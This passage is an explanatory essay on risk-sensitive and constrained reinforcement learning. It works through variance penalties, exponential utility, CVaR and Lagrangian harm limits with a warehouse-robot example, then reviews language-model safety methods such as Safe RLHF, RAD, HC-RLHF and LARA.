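A reward model usually learns from many people, who may have good reasons to disagree. Suppose an answer about a common painkiller can include a long warning about a dangerous interaction with another drug. Ten per cent of annotators take that drug and would pay $100 for the warning. The other 90% find it tedious and would pay $1 to remove it. On average, the warning is worth 0.1 × $100 − 0.9 × $1 = $9.10 per person.

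However, the answer without the warning wins 90% of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward 2.2 higher than the answer with the warning. The gap would be the same if the warning were worth $1 million to each person who needed it, because every choice counts equally. The reward favours leaving the warning out more strongly when a smaller share of people are at risk.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls this problem *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the data. It shows that, with hidden context, ordinary preference training behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats on voters' ballots. The paper proposes predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range can alert developers to an answer that some people find much worse than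 others do. But the range is still learned from choices that don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another, so it can't show whether the minority wants to avoid a boring paragraph or a fatal overdose.

Asking for payments provides that information, but it doesn't settle how to combine people's answers. Whitfill and Slocum avoid the question by treating the preferences as those of a single developer. To make labellers comparable, they also suggest dividing each person's payments by how much those payments vary, which stops rich labellers from counting for more. But it would also shrink the $100 from someone who offers very little for most improvements and a great deal for the one that could save their life.

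## What a weighted sum cannot say about rare disasters

Even if everyone agreed on how much weight each harm should get, a weighted sum could still rate a steady nuisance and a rare disaster as equally bad. Suppose policies A and B do the same job. Policy A does 1 unit of harm on every run. Policy B usually does none, but once in 100 runs it does 100 units. Both average 1 unit per run, so they get the same score whatever weight the designer puts on harm.

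Anyone who prefers option A because option B can go badly wrong needs either a penalty that grows faster than the harm or a way of combining outcomes other than the plain average.

### Measuring the spread of harm

One option is to add a multiple of the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, to the average harm H:

$$E[H] + c\,\text{Var}(H)$$

A's harm never varies, and B's has a variance of 99. With c = 0.01, A scores 1 and B scores 1.99. The designer has to choose c, which is hard to interpret because variance is in squared units.

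Exponential utility makes each extra unit of harm in a run count for more than the one before. The result is easiest to read as a certain equivalent, the harm that would be just as bad if it happened every time:

$$T \ln E\left[e^{H/T}\right]$$

The designer chooses the risk-tolerance parameter T, measured in units of harm. A smaller T means more aversion to spread. A's equivalent is always 1 unit, while B's is about 3.1 when T is 50 and about 18 when T is 20. Adding the same harm to every outcome changes no choice under this formula. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, and it also features in a proposal for making AI agents safer.

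Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction of cases, and the designer chooses that fraction. The worst 5% of B's runs consist of the 1% that do 100 units of damage and another 4% that do none, so B's CVaR is 20.

*Spectral* risk measures generalise this. They rank runs from mildest to worst and give each position q, between 0 and 1, a weight that never falls as the harm rises:

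$$\int_0^1 \phi(q)\,Q(q)\,dq$$

Here Q(q) is the harm at position q, and the weights φ(q) average 1. Equal weights give the ordinary average, while a weight of 20 on the worst 5% and zero elsewhere gives CVaR. The designer has to choose a whole curve of weights. *Distortion* measures do something similar by adjusting the probabilities. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2023) used a version devised by Wang to train simulated robots in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*. With a parameter of 0.5, Wang's version treats a 1% chance of disaster as 3.4%.

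A third policy shows how much these measures differ. Policy C does 10,000 units of harm once in 10,000 runs, so it also averages 1 unit per run.

| Measure | Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance penalty | c = 0.01 | 1 | 2.0 | 101 |
| Exponential utility | T = 50 | 1 | 3.1 | 9,540 |
| CVaR | Worst 5% | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Spectral | Weight of 2q | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
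| Wang distortion | 0.5 | 1 | 3.4 | 6.4 |

CVaR penalizes B much more than exponential utility does, but it penalizes C no more than B. If a policy's only harm is a disaster rarer than 1 in 20, its 5% CVaR is 20 times its average harm, however large the disaster is. Exponential utility, by contrast, is so sensitive to the size of a disaster that, with T at 50, an agent would rather do 9,000 units of harm on every run than follow policy C. A setting that seems moderate for B can be absurd for C, so designers should check their choice against the largest and rarest harm they can think of.

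Variance penalties can also make a policy score worse than one that always does at least as much harm. With c still at 0.01, a policy that always does 1,000 units of harm scores 1,000, while one that does 1,000 units half the time and none otherwise scores 3,000. Bonetti (2022), in *Algorithms for Reward-based Coherent Risk Measures in Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, favours *coherent* measures, which include CVaR, partly because they rule out such rankings.

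*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002) found that judging a policy only by its worst possible outcome is too restrictive for most purposes, although doing so would remove the need to choose a setting.

### Would a larger penalty do the same job?

People often suggest keeping the ordinary average and increasing the penalty for bad outcomes, which works when the harm comes from a single event whose severity the reward function can measure. For exponential utility with T = 50, the designer would set the penalty for h units of harm at $e^{h/50} - 1$. The penalty for a 100-unit disaster is then about 316 times the penalty for a 1-unit harm, instead of 100 times, and B scores worse than A.

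Economists use this kind of curvature to explain why most people would take a guaranteed $900,000 over a coin flip for $2 million. LeTS-Drive's collision penalty has the same kind of curve because it grows with the square of the speed.

The method fails when harm builds up over a run. Suppose B's disaster is a hundred 1-unit leaks in one run instead of a single 100-unit spill. A reward function that scores each step separately gives every leak the same small penalty. A hundred leaks in one run then lose as many points as one leak in each of a hundred runs, so A and B tie again. Increasing the penalty per leak doesn't help, because A leaks just as often on average.

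Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that choosing different step rewards can't get round this in general. They consider rewards that depend only on the current state and action, with a discount factor of at least 0.5. If two such reward functions rank all possible trajectories in the same order, one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Scaling and shifting the return in this way doesn't change the agent's attitude to risk. A designer therefore can't write a second reward function whose return is the exponential, logarithm or square root of the first function's return.

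As an exception, the final reward can depend on the total if the agent's current state reveals everything that has happened so far. For example, the squared time penalty discussed earlier requires the car's state to include how many minutes have passed. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore suggest adding a history of past rewards to the state. They also warn that reward shaping that is safe with an ordinary return may change the best policy once a curve is applied to the return.

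The order of the calculation also matters. Applying a curve to each run's total and then averaging gives A and B different scores. Averaging first gives them the same score, because both averages are 1. Vamplew and colleagues recommend applying the curve first when people care about each run, and averaging first when they care only about the average over many runs.

Even a penalty based on the full record of a run cannot reproduce CVaR. A policy that does 100 units of harm in 5% of runs and none in the rest has a 5% CVaR of 100, and so does a policy that does 100 units every time. The two policies would have the same average penalty only if 5% of the penalty for 100 units equaled the whole penalty, which is possible only if the penalty is zero. CVaR depends on how likely the other outcomes were, while a reward function scores only the outcome that occurred. The tie is also a good reason not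 to use CVaR alone, because few people would consider a 5% chance of disaster as bad as a certain one.

### Other goals that one reward cannot express

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for several rewards. If a single reward function of this kind ranks all policies as the designer wants, some weighted sum of the original rewards gives the same ranking. Apart from trivial cases, designers therefore cannot use such a function to put one objective strictly above another, judge a policy by its worst-performing objective, or require a minimum on one objective before maximising another.

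How much this matters depends on what a reward function is for. If it only has to make one chosen policy the best, a suitable reward function almost always exists, because any policy that takes a fixed action in each state can be optimal under some reward. Skalse and Abate also require the reward to rank all the other policies correctly, because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best one. That requirement seems reasonable for rare disasters, since a slightly imperfect policy could be dangerous.

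Some instructions are about what an agent *could* do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". An ordinary reward function scores what happened, so it can't express this instruction in every environment. A designer can write a reward for one environment by listing the states from which return is possible, but has to repeat the work whenever the environment changes.

Instructions like this are useful when disasters are too rare to show up in a simulator. An agent that avoids every state that could quickly lead to an accident may stay safe even if the simulator underestimates the chance of one.

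### Training on the worst runs

A designer who uses one of these measures has to change the training algorithm as well as the reward. Markowitz and colleagues' algorithm sorts each batch of 30 runs by total reward and uses a run's rank to set how much it influences learning. It can represent exponential utility, CVaR or Wang's distortion by changing two curves, one for the value of each outcome and one for the weight of each rank. In simulated obstacle courses, moderately pessimistic weights reduced accidents and raised the total reward. Training took only 13% longer than with a standard algorithm.

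But sorting the runs doesn't help if none of them contains a disaster. With B's 1% chance of disaster, about 74% of 30-run batches would contain none, and with policy C, 99.7% would contain none. In those batches, giving the worst run more influence only teaches the agent to avoid minor mishaps.

Concentrating on bad runs can also stop an agent from improving. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) point out that standard risk-averse methods often ignore strategies with high returns because their runs fall outside the worst fraction. They prove that under certain conditions this inevitably leaves the agent stuck, and they propose a "soft risk" mechanism to avoid this.

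Another difficulty is that many algorithms work out the value of a situation from the next step's reward and the value of the situation that follows. This shortcut doesn't work directly for CVaR, because whether an outcome belongs to the worst 5% depends on everything else that could have happened since the start. Researchers have tried to restore the shortcut by tracking how the risk level changes during the run. Hau, Delage and colleagues show that popular versions of this method can miss the best policy, however finely they divide the risk levels.

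### Comparing a language model's whole range of harm

Language-model training usually maximises an average too. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that a model that people usually prefer but that occasionally gives a catastrophic answer can score the same as one that never does. Safe RLHF's separate limit on harm doesn't solve this, because it applies only to average harm.

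*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces that limit with a comparison between the new model and a reference model, the model before reinforcement learning. Its method, RAD, aims for *first-order stochastic dominance*. The new model achieves this if, for every level of harm, it is no more likely than the reference to exceed that level. Such a model is at least as good as the reference under every spectral measure, so people with different risk attitudes could agree on it. But dominance often doesn't settle which of two options is better. Neither A nor B dominates, for example, because A is more likely to do some harm and B is more likely to do over 50 units.

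Because RAD can't impose dominance directly, it ranks each model's answers from least to most harmful and compares the two models position by position. It averages the improvements and requires the average to reach a set amount. Positions where the new model is worse count as zero, not as a loss. If A were the reference, B's average improvement would be 0.99 from its harmless runs, with nothing deducted for its disasters. With all the weight on the worst 5%, B's average would still be 0.8, even though its CVaR is 20 times A's. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the losses disappearing, and say that the losses typically approach zero by the end of training.

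They tested RAD on a 3-billion-parameter model, with several ways of weighting the positions. The first column of results below shows the share of answers rated safe by the harm model used in training. For the other two columns, GPT-4o-mini compared each model's answers with those from Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The remaining comparisons were ties.

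| Model | Safe answers | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, weights rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, worst 10% only | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |

Most of the benefit seems to come from giving the worst answers more weight, since RAD with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF. The version trained on the worst 10% of answers reduced harm in that group, but it had a higher average harm score than Safe RLHF and its answers were less helpful. Its HarmBench lead is small compared with the variation between training runs. A version that concentrated on answers around the 90th percentile, without covering everything beyond it, did worst, with 88% safe answers.

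None of these weightings puts much emphasis on very rare disasters. Averaging the worst 10% multiplies the expected harm of a rare disaster by 10, and the exponential weights multiply it by at most about 3.2. Under either weighting, an agent could still accept a small enough chance of an answer a million times as harmful as usual.

### Choosing the risk level at the time of use

A risk level chosen before training may not suit every use. Vamplew and colleagues propose training policies for many CVaR levels at once, so that a person can compare the resulting behaviour before choosing. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single language model with an adjustable risk level, α, which is the fraction of worst answers that count.

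During training, the algorithm picks a prompt and a value of α and has the model write several answers. A second network predicts the score that separates the worst fraction from the rest, and training improves the answers that fall below it. A small part of the model, which adds about 1% to its parameters, changes with α. Liu and colleagues trained the model at five values of α between 0.1 and 0.9 and tested it at values in between.

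The scores below measure how well a 70-million-parameter model avoids harm, averaged over the worst 20% or the worst 80% of its answers. Higher scores mean safer answers.

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Given the risk level in the prompt, without training | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Trained for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Trained separately for each level tested | 8.58 | 9.21 |
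| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matched the models trained separately for each level. But there was little reason to adjust it on this task. Avoiding harm was the only goal, so the more cautious model, trained for the worst 10%, did almost as well on the worst 80% as the model trained for that level. The choice of level mattered more when the task was to write positive film reviews. The model trained for the worst 10% then scored 0.79 on the worst 80%, compared with 0.91 for the model trained for that level, although results varied widely between runs.

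Liu and colleagues say that no field using CVaR has a generally accepted procedure for choosing α. Analysts in the energy industry often try values from 0.1 down to 0.01. An adjustable α also lets someone make a model less cautious, so Liu and colleagues recommend restricting users to a tested range in high-stakes work such as medicine.

### Should spread matter in its own right?

Expected utility theory allows people to dislike risk, but only through the value they put on each outcome. If B's disaster is more than 100 times as bad as A's usual harm, its utility should reflect that. Once the utilities are right, the spread of outcomes makes no further difference.

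The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that rational people can care about spread as well. In her *risk-weighted expected utility*, which Easwaran (2026) sets out in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, the calculation starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by R(p). Here p is the probability of doing at least that well, and R is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If R(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If R(p) = p², unlikely improvements count for less, and policy B is worth

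$$-100 + 0.99^2 \times 100 = -1.99$$

compared with −1 for A. This is the same result as the spectral measure with a weight of 2q, because the two formulas are equivalent.

Buchak argues that when someone chooses a gamble as a means to an end, improving any possible outcome must make the gamble better, but she sees no reason why the improvement should count in proportion to its probability. Her formula can also reproduce the Allais choices. Suppose winning nothing is worth 0, $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth 2. With R(p) = p², the first gamble is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, slightly less than the certain million. In the second problem, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.02, and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth only 0.0121.

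Easwaran extends the formula by letting R rise to infinity, which gives the worst outcome unlimited weight. A then ranks above B even if B's disaster happens once in a trillion runs. Unlike a rule based only on the worst outcome, this version still ranks a policy higher if it makes the same disaster rarer. But a car following it would stay parked, as it would if safety ranked strictly above progress.

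Defenders of expected utility object that an agent following Buchak's formula may abandon its own plans. In the first Allais problem, suppose chance first decides whether the agent falls into the 89% of cases that pay $1 million whichever option it picks. If not, it chooses between a certain $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Beforehand, it plans to take the certain million. But if it reaches the choice, it values the gamble at (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 and changes its mind, without learning anything it hadn't planned for. Training methods that value one situation at a time have a similar conflict with CVaR. One answer is that a rational agent should stick to its original plan, but then its choices depend on dangers that have already passed.

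Another objection is that harm averages out over many runs. If a company runs policy B 10,000 times a year and the disasters are independent, the total harm will usually be within about 2,000 units of the 10,000 that A would cause. Applying Buchak's formula with R(p) = p² to the yearly total makes B only about 6% worse than A, whereas applying it to each run makes B almost twice as bad. So for a large fleet, penalizing the spread of harm on each trip can greatly overstate how much the company's total harm varies.

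That argument depends on the disasters being independent. If every copy of an agent runs the same software, one fault could affect them all. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that every run of B goes wrong. The average is still 10,000 units a year, but the total in a bad year is a million units. Under the formula, B is again almost twice as bad as A.

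## Setting a limit on harm in place of a weight

Few people have an opinion about how many points a car should lose for a collision, but many could say how often it can acceptably crash. For example, a designer could require the car to crash no more often than a sober teenager, about once every 75,000 kilometres, and let it drive as efficiently as it can within that limit.

The usual mathematical form of this requirement is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its possible states, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the reward for each step. The constrained version counts harm separately from reward. The agent's problem is then to

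$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(\pi) \le d$$

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π with no penalty for harm, H(π) is its expected harm, and d is the harm limit. A task can have several limits, such as one on collisions and another on near misses.

### Three policies and a 3% limit

Suppose a warehouse robot has three possible policies:

| Policy | Reward per run | Chance of harm |
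|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0% |
| Careful | 6 | 1% |
| Fast | 10 | 5% |

With a penalty of P points per harm, careful scores 6 − 0.01P and fast scores 10 − 0.05P. Careful beats fast when P is above 100 and beats idle when P is below 600, so the robot chooses careful at any penalty between those values. A designer who tried 150, 300 and 500 would see no difference in its behavior, but at 700 the robot would stop working.

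Now suppose the designer sets a limit of 3% instead. Always choosing fast breaks the limit, while always choosing careful does harm in only 1% of runs. The best policy is to choose between the two at random before each run, with equal chance. This earns 8 points on average and does harm in exactly 3% of runs. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy under a limit may have to be random.

No fixed penalty makes the even mixture score higher than every alternative. At a penalty of exactly 100, careful and fast both score 5, so every mixture of them also scores 5.

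The 100 is still informative, because it is the weight that the limit implies. Tightening the limit from 3% to 2% changes the best mixture to three parts careful and one part fast, and reduces the reward from 8 to 7. Giving up 1 point to avoid one percentage point of harm is the same as giving up 100 points to avoid one harm.

| Harm limit | Best policy | Reward | Price per harm |
|---|---|---|---|
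| 0.5% | Half idle, half careful | 3 | 600 |
| 2% | Three quarters careful, one quarter fast | 7 | 100 |
| 3% | Half careful, half fast | 8 | 100 |
| 6% | Fast | 10 | 0 |

So there is still an exchange rate between reward and harm. The designer chooses how much harm to allow, and the rate follows from what the task makes possible.

### How training finds the price

In a real task nobody can list the policies, so the training algorithm has to find the price by itself. The standard approach combines the reward and the limit in one formula, called the Lagrangian:

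$$L = J(\pi) - \lambda\,(H(\pi) - d)$$

The number λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, which can't go below zero. While λ stays fixed, the λd part is a constant, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ per harm. The method then adjusts λ as training goes on:

1. Train the policy for a while with a penalty of λ per harm.
2. Measure its average harm, H.
3. Replace λ with λ + α(H − d), or with zero if the result is negative. The step size α sets how fast λ moves.
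4. Repeat.

The penalty rises when the policy does more harm than the limit allows and falls when it does less. A lower penalty lets the policy pursue more reward.

Suppose the warehouse robot's limit is 3%, α is 1,000 and λ starts at zero. The robot chooses fast, which does harm in 5% of runs, two percentage points over the limit, so λ rises by 1,000 × 0.02 = 20. After five rounds λ is 100, and fast and careful tie. If the robot chooses fast when they tie, λ rises to 120 and careful wins, 4.8 points to 4. Harm then drops to 1%, λ returns to 100, and the robot keeps alternating between the two policies. Its average harm across these rounds is 3%, but if training stops after a fast round, the finished robot does harm in 5% of runs.

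Neural networks change more gradually than this but have the same problem. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) saw the harm and the multiplier swing up and down throughout the training of a simulated robot. The ordinary update adds up past violations, so λ keeps rising as long as harm is above the limit, even when harm is falling quickly. Their remedy also uses the size of the current violation and how fast harm is changing, as many industrial controllers do. This damped the swings and greatly reduced violations.

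Violations during training matter most when the agent learns around real people or equipment. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy that runs during training to meet the limits, including those used only to explore.

An adjustable penalty is useful because the right fixed penalty differs widely between tasks. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained six simulated robots to keep their average motor torque below 25%, to make the motors last longer. A fixed penalty of 0.1 was too strict for a running robot, which averaged 13.9% torque and earned a reward of −0.4, and too lenient for a swimming robot, which averaged 32.8%. With an adjustable multiplier, the runner averaged 26.7% and earned 1,547, and the swimmer averaged 24%. Three of the six robots finished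 slightly over the limit, so the method does not guarantee that the limit will be met.

If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps growing. That is at least a useful warning, because optimizing a weighted sum would still produce a policy, with no sign that the requirement was impossible.

### A policy that no penalty selects

Suppose the warehouse robot has a fourth policy, steady, which earns 7 points and does harm in 3% of runs. With a penalty of P for harm, it scores 7 − 0.03P. Fast scores higher than steady when P is below 150, and careful does when P is above 50, so no penalty makes steady the best choice.

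A 3% limit does select it if the robot can't mix policies at random, because fast exceeds the limit and careful earns only 6 points. If the robot can mix them, an even mixture of careful and fast is better, because it earns 8 points for the same average harm.

But there are good reasons to forbid mixing. A worker who meets the robot on a fast run faces a 5% risk, no matter how careful its other runs are. An inspector who watches a few runs may see only careful ones. Many companies would also want every copy of a product to behave the same way.

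The basic Lagrangian method can miss the steady policy too. At any moment it maximises reward minus some penalty, and another policy scores higher than the steady one at every penalty, so training would swing between the careful and fast policies as before.

### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* that designers should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements.

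Ramirez and colleagues start with a mathematical example much like the steady policy. A designer wants to make cos x as small as possible, for x between 0° and 90°, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30°, where cos x is 0.87. A designer who uses a fixed penalty c minimises cos x + c sin x instead. If c is below 1, the result is 90°, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the result is 0°, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. No value of c gives 30°. A Lagrangian method with a damped update found the right answer at all eight limits they tried.

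A weighted sum can miss the best solution wherever the curve of possible trade-offs bends inward. A designer can't easily check for this in advance, because that requires knowing the curve's shape near the limit, which means solving the constrained problem.

Even when a suitable penalty exists, finding it can take many attempts. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network that needed at least half its parameters set to zero. The search started with one penalty that left 25% of the parameters in use and another that left 85%, then tried five more, each halfway between the closest two so far, for a total of seven full training runs. A constrained method can reach the target in one run, which in their tests took about 2% to 5% longer than a run with a penalty.

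In another experiment, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target. Fifteen of the same 20 numbers did when used as step sizes for a multiplier. The paper acknowledges that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked. The comparison still shows that a multiplier's step size needs much less precision than a penalty, because it affects how well training solves the problem without changing the problem itself.

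The argument about accountability matters most for safety. If a company has said that at most 1 answer in 1,000 may be unsafe, raising that limit to 5 in 1,000 plainly relaxes the standard. With a fixed penalty, an engineer can produce the same change by lowering a coefficient from 8 to 3, which looks like routine tuning. The company can still measure how many answers are unsafe afterwards, but it has no stated limit to compare the result with.

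Ramirez and colleagues limit their claim to real requirements. They consider a penalty more suitable when a designer merely wants less of something or has no meaningful threshold in mind. They also concede that constrained training can oscillate or fail to settle, and that a model which meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data. They respond that fixed penalties have the same problem with new data, and that the instability is a reason to improve constrained methods.

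The scope matters for driving, because people don't treat road safety as strictly non-negotiable. Governments put a price on small risks of death, and a designer who accepts that price has a principled basis for the weight and may not need a limit. The case for a limit is stronger when the threshold comes from outside the project, as a legal standard does, or when nobody can defend a price.

### Safe RLHF

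Language models have no equivalent of the Department of Transportation's price list. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), each annotator who compares two answers has to decide privately how much helpfulness makes up for a given harm.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark each answer safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech and financial crime. The annotators then ranked answers for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall judgement.

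Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model should give unsafe answers a positive score and safe ones a negative score. They then used reinforcement learning to maximise average helpfulness, with a multiplier to keep the average cost within a limit. They originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but settled for limiting the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe.

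After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated its answers more helpful. These improvements weren't due to the limit alone, because each round added new human judgements, and from the second round the researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

A better test of the limit is the comparison in "Safe RLHF" with seven fixed weights on the cost score, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and weights of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged that they improved the model less than the limit did.

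It isn't obvious why Safe RLHF did better than all seven fixed weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that if training could produce any policy, some fixed weight would match the best result under this kind of limit, so there would be no equivalent of the steady policy. Real networks can't represent every policy, so there may be results that a limit can reach and no fixed weight can. But Safe RLHF may also have done better because none of the seven weights was quite right, or because changing the weight as the model improves helps.

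### Later versions

An average cost measured on a sample of answers can fall below the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guard against this with a method called HC-RLHF. During training, it applies the limit to the average cost plus a safety margin. The finished model then answers prompts held back from training, and the method calculates an upper bound on its true average cost:

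$$\bar{c} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average cost of m answers, s is the standard deviation of those costs, and t depends on how confident the designer wants to be. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

Suppose the limit is 0, the average harm score is −0.1, the standard deviation is 3 and the designer wants 90% confidence. With 4,000 test answers, the upper bound on the average is −0.04 and the model passes, but with 1,000 the bound is +0.02 and the same model fails. A designer who can't run many tests therefore has to train a safer model to pass.

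In 30 trials at 90% confidence, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. That is just enough to suggest a true failure rate below 10%. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test set, but people trying to get around the safeguards will send different kinds.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove the multiplier and use a fixed penalty that applies only to harm above the limit:

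$$J(\pi) - P\,\max(0,\; H(\pi) - d)$$

Ramirez and colleagues criticise other kinds of penalty but explicitly exempt this one. With a 3% limit, any P above 100 makes the warehouse robot choose the even mixture of careful and fast. If it can't mix policies, any P above 150 makes it choose steady. The penalty only has to be large enough, because harm below the limit loses no points, so a larger P can't make the robot stay idle.

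Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under this formula exceeds the limit by at most ε if P is at least the maximum reward divided by ε. For the robot, guaranteeing an excess of no more than 0.1 percentage points would take a penalty of 10/0.001 = 10,000, far above the 100 or 150 that is enough. In practice they try several values and choose a moderate penalty, so the guarantee is looser than readers may expect from the word "certifiable". The guarantee also holds only if training finds the best policy.

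Human judges favoured Pandit and colleagues' model over Safe RLHF in about 59% of comparisons on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, with ties counted as half. But the researchers changed both the cost model and the penalty, so these results don't show how much the penalty contributed.

Both methods require retraining when the limit changes. LARA, a method from Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, changes how a system chooses among a model's answers without retraining the model. In the simplest version, the model writes several answers and the system picks the one with the highest value of helpfulness − λ × cost. If one answer has a helpfulness of 3 and a cost of 4, and another has a helpfulness of 1.5 and a cost of 0, the system picks the harmless answer once λ is above 0.375.

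LARA sets λ using a small set of sample prompts. Raising λ never increases the average harm, so a simple search can find the lowest value that meets the limit. For one 3-billion-parameter model, that value was 0.6. With a lower λ the model exceeded the limit, and a higher λ reduced its helpfulness more than the limit required.

Safe RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and safety in their tests. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, changing λ made little difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which tended to give the same answers high marks for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They may be right, but most of the evidence that λ works still comes from reward and cost models similar to those used to set it.

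### What a limit leaves undecided

The limit d is a risk tolerance too. Raising it from 1% to 5% takes the warehouse robot from always careful to always fast, and the method doesn't determine which limit is right. Setting a limit also doesn't make it public. Dai and colleagues used a limit of 0 in their first round and a stricter −3 in the other two, and they list these numbers in a table of training settings beside the learning rates. A company could loosen such a limit without announcing it, just as it could lower a weight.

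People can use the final multiplier to partly check the limit. If the reward is in dollars and the limit is on deaths, the multiplier is the dollar value of preventing one death implied by the limit. A value of $200,000 or $5 billion would be a good reason to reconsider the limit, since the official value is $14.2 million.

The limit also needs a unit of exposure. A limit per trip allows more danger per kilometre on short trips than on long ones, and a limit per answer lets total harm grow with the number of users. Discounting can also make the stated figure misleading, because the usual definition discounts future harm in the same way as future reward. With the discounting from the earlier junction example, a car could crash 50 seconds into every drive and still meet a limit of 1%.

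Separate limits can also reduce what robots earn without reducing total harm. Suppose one warehouse robot has a limit of 0.5% and an identical one has a limit of 3%. Together they earn 3 + 8 = 11 points. If both had a limit of 1.75%, their total harm would be the same, but each would earn 6.75 points, for a total of 13.5. Under the separate limits, the first robot gives up 600 points per harm avoided, while the second gives up only 100. Giving both robots the same penalty per harm would avoid this mismatch, which is an advantage of weights when the same people bear the risk.

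#### Averages and units

Because the limit applies to an average, safe answers can make up for dangerous ones. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 9, the average is zero and the model meets a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and reports that about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe at the end of Safe RLHF training. It proposes counting every negative cost as zero before averaging. The ten answers then average 0.9 and break the limit. Pandit and colleagues' formula doesn't prevent safety compensation, because it averages the costs first and ignores the result only if it is below the limit.

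Counting negative costs as zero stops the offsetting, but a designer who worries about rare disasters may still prefer a limit on CVaR or a comparison like RAD's. Other limits apply at every step, such as a minimum distance from the car in front. Kushwaha and colleagues note that these per-step limits are hard to learn, so designers often enforce them with a separate filter that blocks forbidden actions.

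A further problem with language models is that their limits are usually set in the cost model's own units. A regulator can understand one collision per 75,000 kilometres, but an average cost of −3 means nothing without the network that produced it. In Safe RLHF, the safety labels at least tie zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe. HC-RLHF and LARA train their cost models only on comparisons, which don't fix where zero lies. The Inada transformation has the same difficulty with its threshold. HC-RLHF can therefore show with high confidence that a model meets a limit, even though nobody has established what that limit means.

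Pandit and colleagues argue that even the labels don't reliably place zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Five answers to one prompt provide five safety labels but ten comparisons. If all five are safe, the comparisons still push the less safe ones towards higher costs, and some can end up above zero. They used Safe RLHF's cost model to score 1,000 of Safe RLHF's own answers, and it classified only 94 as safe, although human experts judged at least 714 safe. Dai and colleagues had found that their cost models classified 85% to 96% of test answers correctly. The two teams used different prompts. Pandit and colleagues also count any information that could help a criminal as unsafe, but this stricter standard can't explain the gap between 94 and 714, because it should have lowered the experts' count.

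#### Safety below the limit

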